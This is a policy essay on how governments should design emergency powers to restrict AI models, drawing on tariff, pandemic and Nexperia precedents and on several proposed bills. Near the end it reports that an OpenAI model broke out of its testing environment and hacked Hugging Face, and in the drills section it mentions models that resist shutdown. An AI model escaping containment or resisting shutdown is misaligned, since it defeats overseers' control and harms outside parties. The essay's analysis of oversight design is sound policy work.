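In April 2025 Trump used IEEPA to put tariffs on goods from almost every country, treating long-standing trade deficits as an emergency, as The Dispatch noted. The Cato Institute had urged Congress three years earlier to forbid this use. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that IEEPA does not authorize tariffs, so no later president can use it to impose them, however serious the emergency.

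It is debatable whether using this power weakened it. The court was interpreting a 1977 law, so on its reading the power had never existed. But nobody had tested the question for almost fifty years, and a president could have threatened other countries with such tariffs for as long as they believed he could impose them. Using the power so broadly gave thousands of importers a reason to sue, and once the court ruled, the threat was no longer credible. Trump quickly announced a replacement tariff under a 1974 law that limits it to 150 days unless Congress agrees to more, which shows that limiting one power can push a government toward another.

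Legislatures can take powers away too. During the Covid pandemic, American governors and health officials closed businesses and required masks. By September 2021, at least 26 states had passed laws permanently weakening public health powers, according to Kaiser Health News. In Idaho, county commissioners gained a veto over countywide health orders. Pennsylvania's voters amended their constitution so that a governor's emergency declaration ends after 21 days unless the legislature extends it. Congress also voted to end the national Covid emergency despite President Biden's opposition, according to the Heritage Foundation's *The Constitution and Emergencies*.

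These officials had used their powers in the kind of emergency the powers were meant for, so saving a lever for a real emergency doesn't guarantee that it will still be available afterward. The orders lasted for months and affected almost everybody, so many people opposed them. Some of the new laws will also restrict officials who had nothing to do with the Covid rules, in outbreaks that may be deadlier.

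The Dutch Goods Availability Act of 1952 lets a minister protect the supply of essential goods by overriding a company's decisions. The government kept this power in reserve for 73 years, until it used it on September 30, 2025, against the Chinese-owned chipmaker Nexperia. It feared that Nexperia's owner was moving technology and production out of Europe. The order let the minister block the company's major decisions for up to a year.

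Four days later China stopped exports from Nexperia's plant in Dongguan, where the company finished about 70 percent of its chips. The chips are simple and cheap, but carmakers need huge numbers of them, and Honda had to halt production at a factory in Mexico. The Dutch government suspended its order on November 19, after China had begun to allow shipments. The law was still valid after decades of disuse, but the government was not prepared for China to respond by using its own control over the chip supply.

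### Setting a high threshold

A high legal threshold should reassure people who depend on a model, because it rules out most reasons a government might have for cutting them off. This lowers p in the rule pL > F. IEEPA's threshold of an "unusual and extraordinary" threat did little to stop presidents from declaring emergencies, presumably because those words can describe almost anything. The FRONTIER Act's threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, is harder to interpret loosely.

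The definition of catastrophic risk still leaves plenty of room for judgment. According to the sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026), the risk must be "foreseeable" and "material," but the definition sets no minimum probability. Suppose a model has a 1 percent chance of causing an accident that kills 10,000 people. That is an average of 100 deaths, but secretaries could disagree about whether a 1 percent chance is material.

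The threshold would probably have prevented the June order, at least under this power. A model's help with a cyber weapon counts only if it is "not otherwise publicly available." If Anthropic was right that weaker models could do what Fable 5 did, that help was publicly available elsewhere. The government could have replied that the trick might also unlock more dangerous abilities, but it would have had to put that in writing.

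However, a threshold in one law achieves little if the government can use another law with a lower one. The July version would make its emergency power the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. According to the sponsors' summary, the rule covers only restrictions made for that reason, so the Commerce Department might still be able to issue an export control order for a different one, such as keeping a useful technology from rivals. To reassure foreign customers, Congress would also have to limit export controls on models already in service.

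Critics also worry that the bar could be too high. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that Anthropic's draft might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. The draft has almost the same figures as the FRONTIER Act, but a judge would decide whether to stop a model. A judge is less likely than a cabinet secretary to act for political reasons, but would probably know less about AI and take longer.

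### Sparing people who have nothing to do with the danger

The fewer people an order cuts off, the fewer have a reason to look for a workaround or lobby against the power. The July version allows orders that cover only certain people, uses or ways of accessing a model. In June, for example, the government could have asked Anthropic to block requests to find software vulnerabilities and leave everything else running. Microsoft similarly cut off Unit 8200's access to some services in 2025 but kept its other work for Israel.

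Some ways of narrowing an order can also make bystanders more anxious. The June order covered only foreign nationals, and the July version would apparently allow another one like it, since it permits restrictions on "categories of persons." People can avoid a prohibited use, such as writing malware, more easily than they can change their nationality. Orders that restrict dangerous uses should therefore do less damage than orders that restrict nationalities.

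A government loses little by issuing a narrow order, so it may issue more of them. Narrow orders also depend on filters that clever users can get around. Anthropic took about two weeks to train the filter that ended the June dispute. Until it was ready, a narrow order would have relied on a cruder filter that blocked more harmless work or let more dangerous requests through.

### Stated grounds and a right of appeal

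If people know why the government cut off a service and what would bring it back, they can tell whether the same thing could happen to them. Under the July version, an order would have to describe the danger, the restrictions and the conditions for lifting them. The developer could ask for a hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, and then go to a federal court. The secretary would have to answer a developer's request to lift the order within 14 days, and grant it if the danger had passed.

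These rights belong to the developer. The customers who might look for another supplier would learn much less, because the secretary would have to publish final orders but not provisional ones. An order like the June one, which lasted eighteen days, could end while still provisional. A hospital in Lyon might then learn the official reasons only from a notice that the order was over, and parts of that notice might be blacked out. Requiring a short public explanation on the first day would fix much of this.

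The government can usually describe the type of danger without giving the technique, as Anthropic did in June. This weakens the government's best objection, which is that an explanation could teach attackers how to misuse the model. Courts may also be too slow to help. Anthropic waited from March until late August for a judge to strike down one of the Pentagon's designations, and by then the Pentagon had moved most of its classified work to other suppliers.

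### Automatic expiry

An expiry date means that someone has to decide to continue a restriction. Without one, the restriction may last simply because nobody wants to take the blame for lifting it. But an expiry date is a weak limit if the person who benefits from the power can renew it. IEEPA emergencies expire every year unless the president renews them, and one that President Carter declared has lasted for more than four decades.

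The European Union tried a stricter rule for its main economic sanctions on Russia, which end every six months unless all the member governments agree to continue them. The governments renewed them every time from 2014 through 2025, though Hungary used the deadlines to bargain. In December 2025 the EU moved its freeze on the Russian central bank's assets to a treaty article intended for severe economic difficulties, so that the freeze no longer needed this vote.

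The FRONTIER Act's limits fall between the two. The secretary could not issue a second provisional order on the same facts, and each renewal of a final order would need a new written finding based on current conditions. But the secretary alone would make that finding. A 45-day provisional order followed by a 90-day final order could keep a restriction in place for about four and a half months before its first renewal, more than seven times as long as the June order.

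Requiring Congress to approve an extension would be a stronger check. The proposed ARTICLE ONE Act would have ended national emergencies after 30 days unless Congress approved them. Schmidt writes in *The Dangerous Normalization of Emergency Powers* that it passed committees in both chambers in December 2024 with only one vote against, but that nobody reintroduced it in the next Congress. With a strict deadline, a dangerous model could return to use because legislators are on holiday or can't agree. A company that knows the date may also wait for it instead of fixing the problem.

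### Guaranteed access for allies

Washington could promise allied countries that it will not cut off their access if they meet agreed security rules. The EU sought this guarantee in 2026 but did not get it. According to Reiners, American controls on frontier models have only tightened since the G7 talks on "trusted partners."

The history of GPS suggests that a promise reassures people more if it is hard to break. The closest AI equivalent to satellites that can't degrade the public signal would be a working copy of a model kept in an allied country, out of Washington's reach. That would be very reassuring, but a spy could steal the copy, and Washington could not shut it down in a real emergency.

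A less drastic promise would be that allied users lose a model only when American users lose it too. American voters and companies would then have the same interest as Europeans in keeping shutdowns rare. Washington could still turn off a model that was dangerous to everyone, but it could no longer deny allies a model that Americans kept using, even if it distrusted an ally's security.

Even a generous guarantee would probably not end Europe's search for alternatives, because Europeans also want their own AI companies. But it might persuade a bank or ministry that needs a backup to settle for a cheap one.

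### Keeping safety out of trade talks

If a government trades away safety restrictions for other benefits, people will reasonably suspect that it imposed them to get those benefits. The United States has repeatedly bargained with its chip controls. In 2018 Trump lifted the ban on ZTE during trade talks, after a personal appeal from Xi Jinping, and his administration struck similar bargains in 2025 over Nvidia's H20 chip and rare earths. A foreign customer could fairly conclude that the next order about a dangerous model might also be open to negotiation.

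A government could keep emergency powers over AI separate from trade policy, as the Obama administration did with its nuclear sanctions on Iran, by giving those powers to an agency with no role in trade. The three main bills in Congress instead put the new regulator in the Commerce Department, which promotes American exports. Two of them, FRONTIER and SAFE, give the emergency power to the Commerce Secretary. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the FRONTIER Act, points out that the secretary would also appoint the official in charge of AI security, who would have no fixed term.

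The Commerce Department has experience with export controls that a new agency would lack. Separating safety from trade would also mean giving up something to bargain with, and the other side may refuse to separate the two. China, for example, answered the Dutch order against Nexperia with an export ban even though the Dutch had not asked Beijing for any trade concession.

### Giving several countries a say

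Requiring several governments to approve a cut-off would make hasty cut-offs less likely. More suppliers would also take part, so the target would have fewer alternative suppliers. And governments that helped to make a decision have less reason to work around it, as Europe's different reactions when Iran was cut off in 2012 and 2018 suggest.

The main objection to requiring every member to agree is that any one of them might block a decision. The Wassenaar Arrangement, which replaced CoCom as the forum for coordinating export controls, includes Russia and works by consensus. Since invading Ukraine, Russia has used its vote to hold up new controls, so the United States and its allies have had to coordinate outside the group. A smaller group of allies could use a majority vote, or let one country act alone for a few days and require the others to approve anything longer.

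Sharing control among countries would work better for chips than for hosted models. Several countries are home to essential parts of the chip supply chain and can refuse to cooperate, but the US government can turn off an American model by itself. It would have to share that power voluntarily, and no president has shown much interest in doing so.

### Practicing a shutdown without cutting anyone off

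A government can learn a lot about a control lever without using it on anyone. The US military regularly jams GPS over parts of the western United States for training and warns pilots in advance. An AI developer could run a safer exercise on a duplicate of its service, using invented requests and a practice order. Staff would have to authenticate the order, find every copy of the model, and block the right users from reaching it.

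Finding every route to a model is hard. In its guide to the June order, Greenberg Traurig warned companies that they might be using Fable 5 through sales software, automated agents or a cloud partner, and that some systems switch to the newest model automatically. A drill could also have shown beforehand that Anthropic couldn't check nationality. The government might then have written a different order, or at least known that its order would cut off Americans.

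The July "kill switch" bill would fine companies up to $2 million a day if they lacked the ability to shut down a model, and up to $20 million a day if they disobeyed an order. But a shutdown procedure can go untested for years before anyone learns that it doesn't work. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* rightly asks whether anyone has tested the procedure. Customers need practice too, because a hospital that has rehearsed switching to another model will lose less in a real shutdown, though it will also find it easier to leave its original provider permanently.

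Drills have other drawbacks. If developers practice sorting users by nationality, the government can more easily cut off foreigners alone, and foreign governments will notice. Governments could reduce this problem by inviting allied observers and practicing only orders that treat all users alike. A test on a duplicate also can't show how a model that resists shutdown would behave in its usual setting.

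### The risks of holding back

This restraint might make a government act too late. The FRONTIER Act partly addresses that risk by letting the secretary issue a provisional order without warning if there is no time to give one. The order would take effect as soon as the company received it. A bigger cause of delay could be officials not knowing about the danger. In July 2026 an OpenAI model broke out of its testing environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, Hugging Face reported the attack first, and OpenAI explained it five days later.

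Under the July version, a developer would have 72 hours to report such an incident. Independent inspectors who found an imminent catastrophic risk would also have 72 hours to alert the secretary, but only about five companies are large enough to need these inspectors. According to the commentary, the bill also doesn't require the secretary to act and provides no money for the new office. Faster reporting and more staff would probably speed up an emergency order more than a lower threshold would.

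A power that is never used may also fail when it is needed. The Nexperia case partly supports this worry. The Dutch order took effect immediately, but the minister had no authority over the factory in Dongguan, and Nexperia's Chinese unit told its staff not to follow instructions from the Netherlands. An earlier, less important use might have exposed that weakness, but officials might also have found it by spending a few days working out how China could respond. Such exercises are much less disruptive than a real cut-off.

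High thresholds also leave smaller harms unaddressed. A model that helps criminals steal $10 million would fall far below the FRONTIER Act's limit. A government that has only an emergency power will be tempted to stretch it to cover such cases, so the best protection for that power may be an ordinary regulator with milder tools, such as fines and required repairs. Under the SAFE AI draft, the emergency power would be one of the few tools available at first, because the secretary could halt models almost immediately but most other measures would start 18 months later.

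Checking models before release would help too, because people don't depend on a model they have never used. If the government had found the weakness in Fable 5 a month earlier, it could have delayed the launch without taking anything away from customers. This is the best argument for the MONITOR Act's requirement that developers get approval first. Hashim and colleagues think the requirement would in effect formalize the Trump administration's current approach, even though the June executive order rejected licensing.

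But requiring approval before release can itself become routine interference. A government could delay a model to punish a company it dislikes, or approve it for use only by Americans. In *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers*, Frazier (2026) warns that fear of AI could get officials used to invoking emergency powers before any emergency occurs. A licensing system avoids becoming routine interference only if it has published standards and deadlines.

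None of these designs would let a government recall an open-weight model. Under the July version, an order would also cover modified copies of a model and new models trained largely on its answers, but it would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly work with them. Anyone else who had already downloaded the model could keep running it, and a developer in China could ignore the order. A government could ask cloud companies to stop running a dangerous model for their customers, but it could do very little about copies on privately owned machines.
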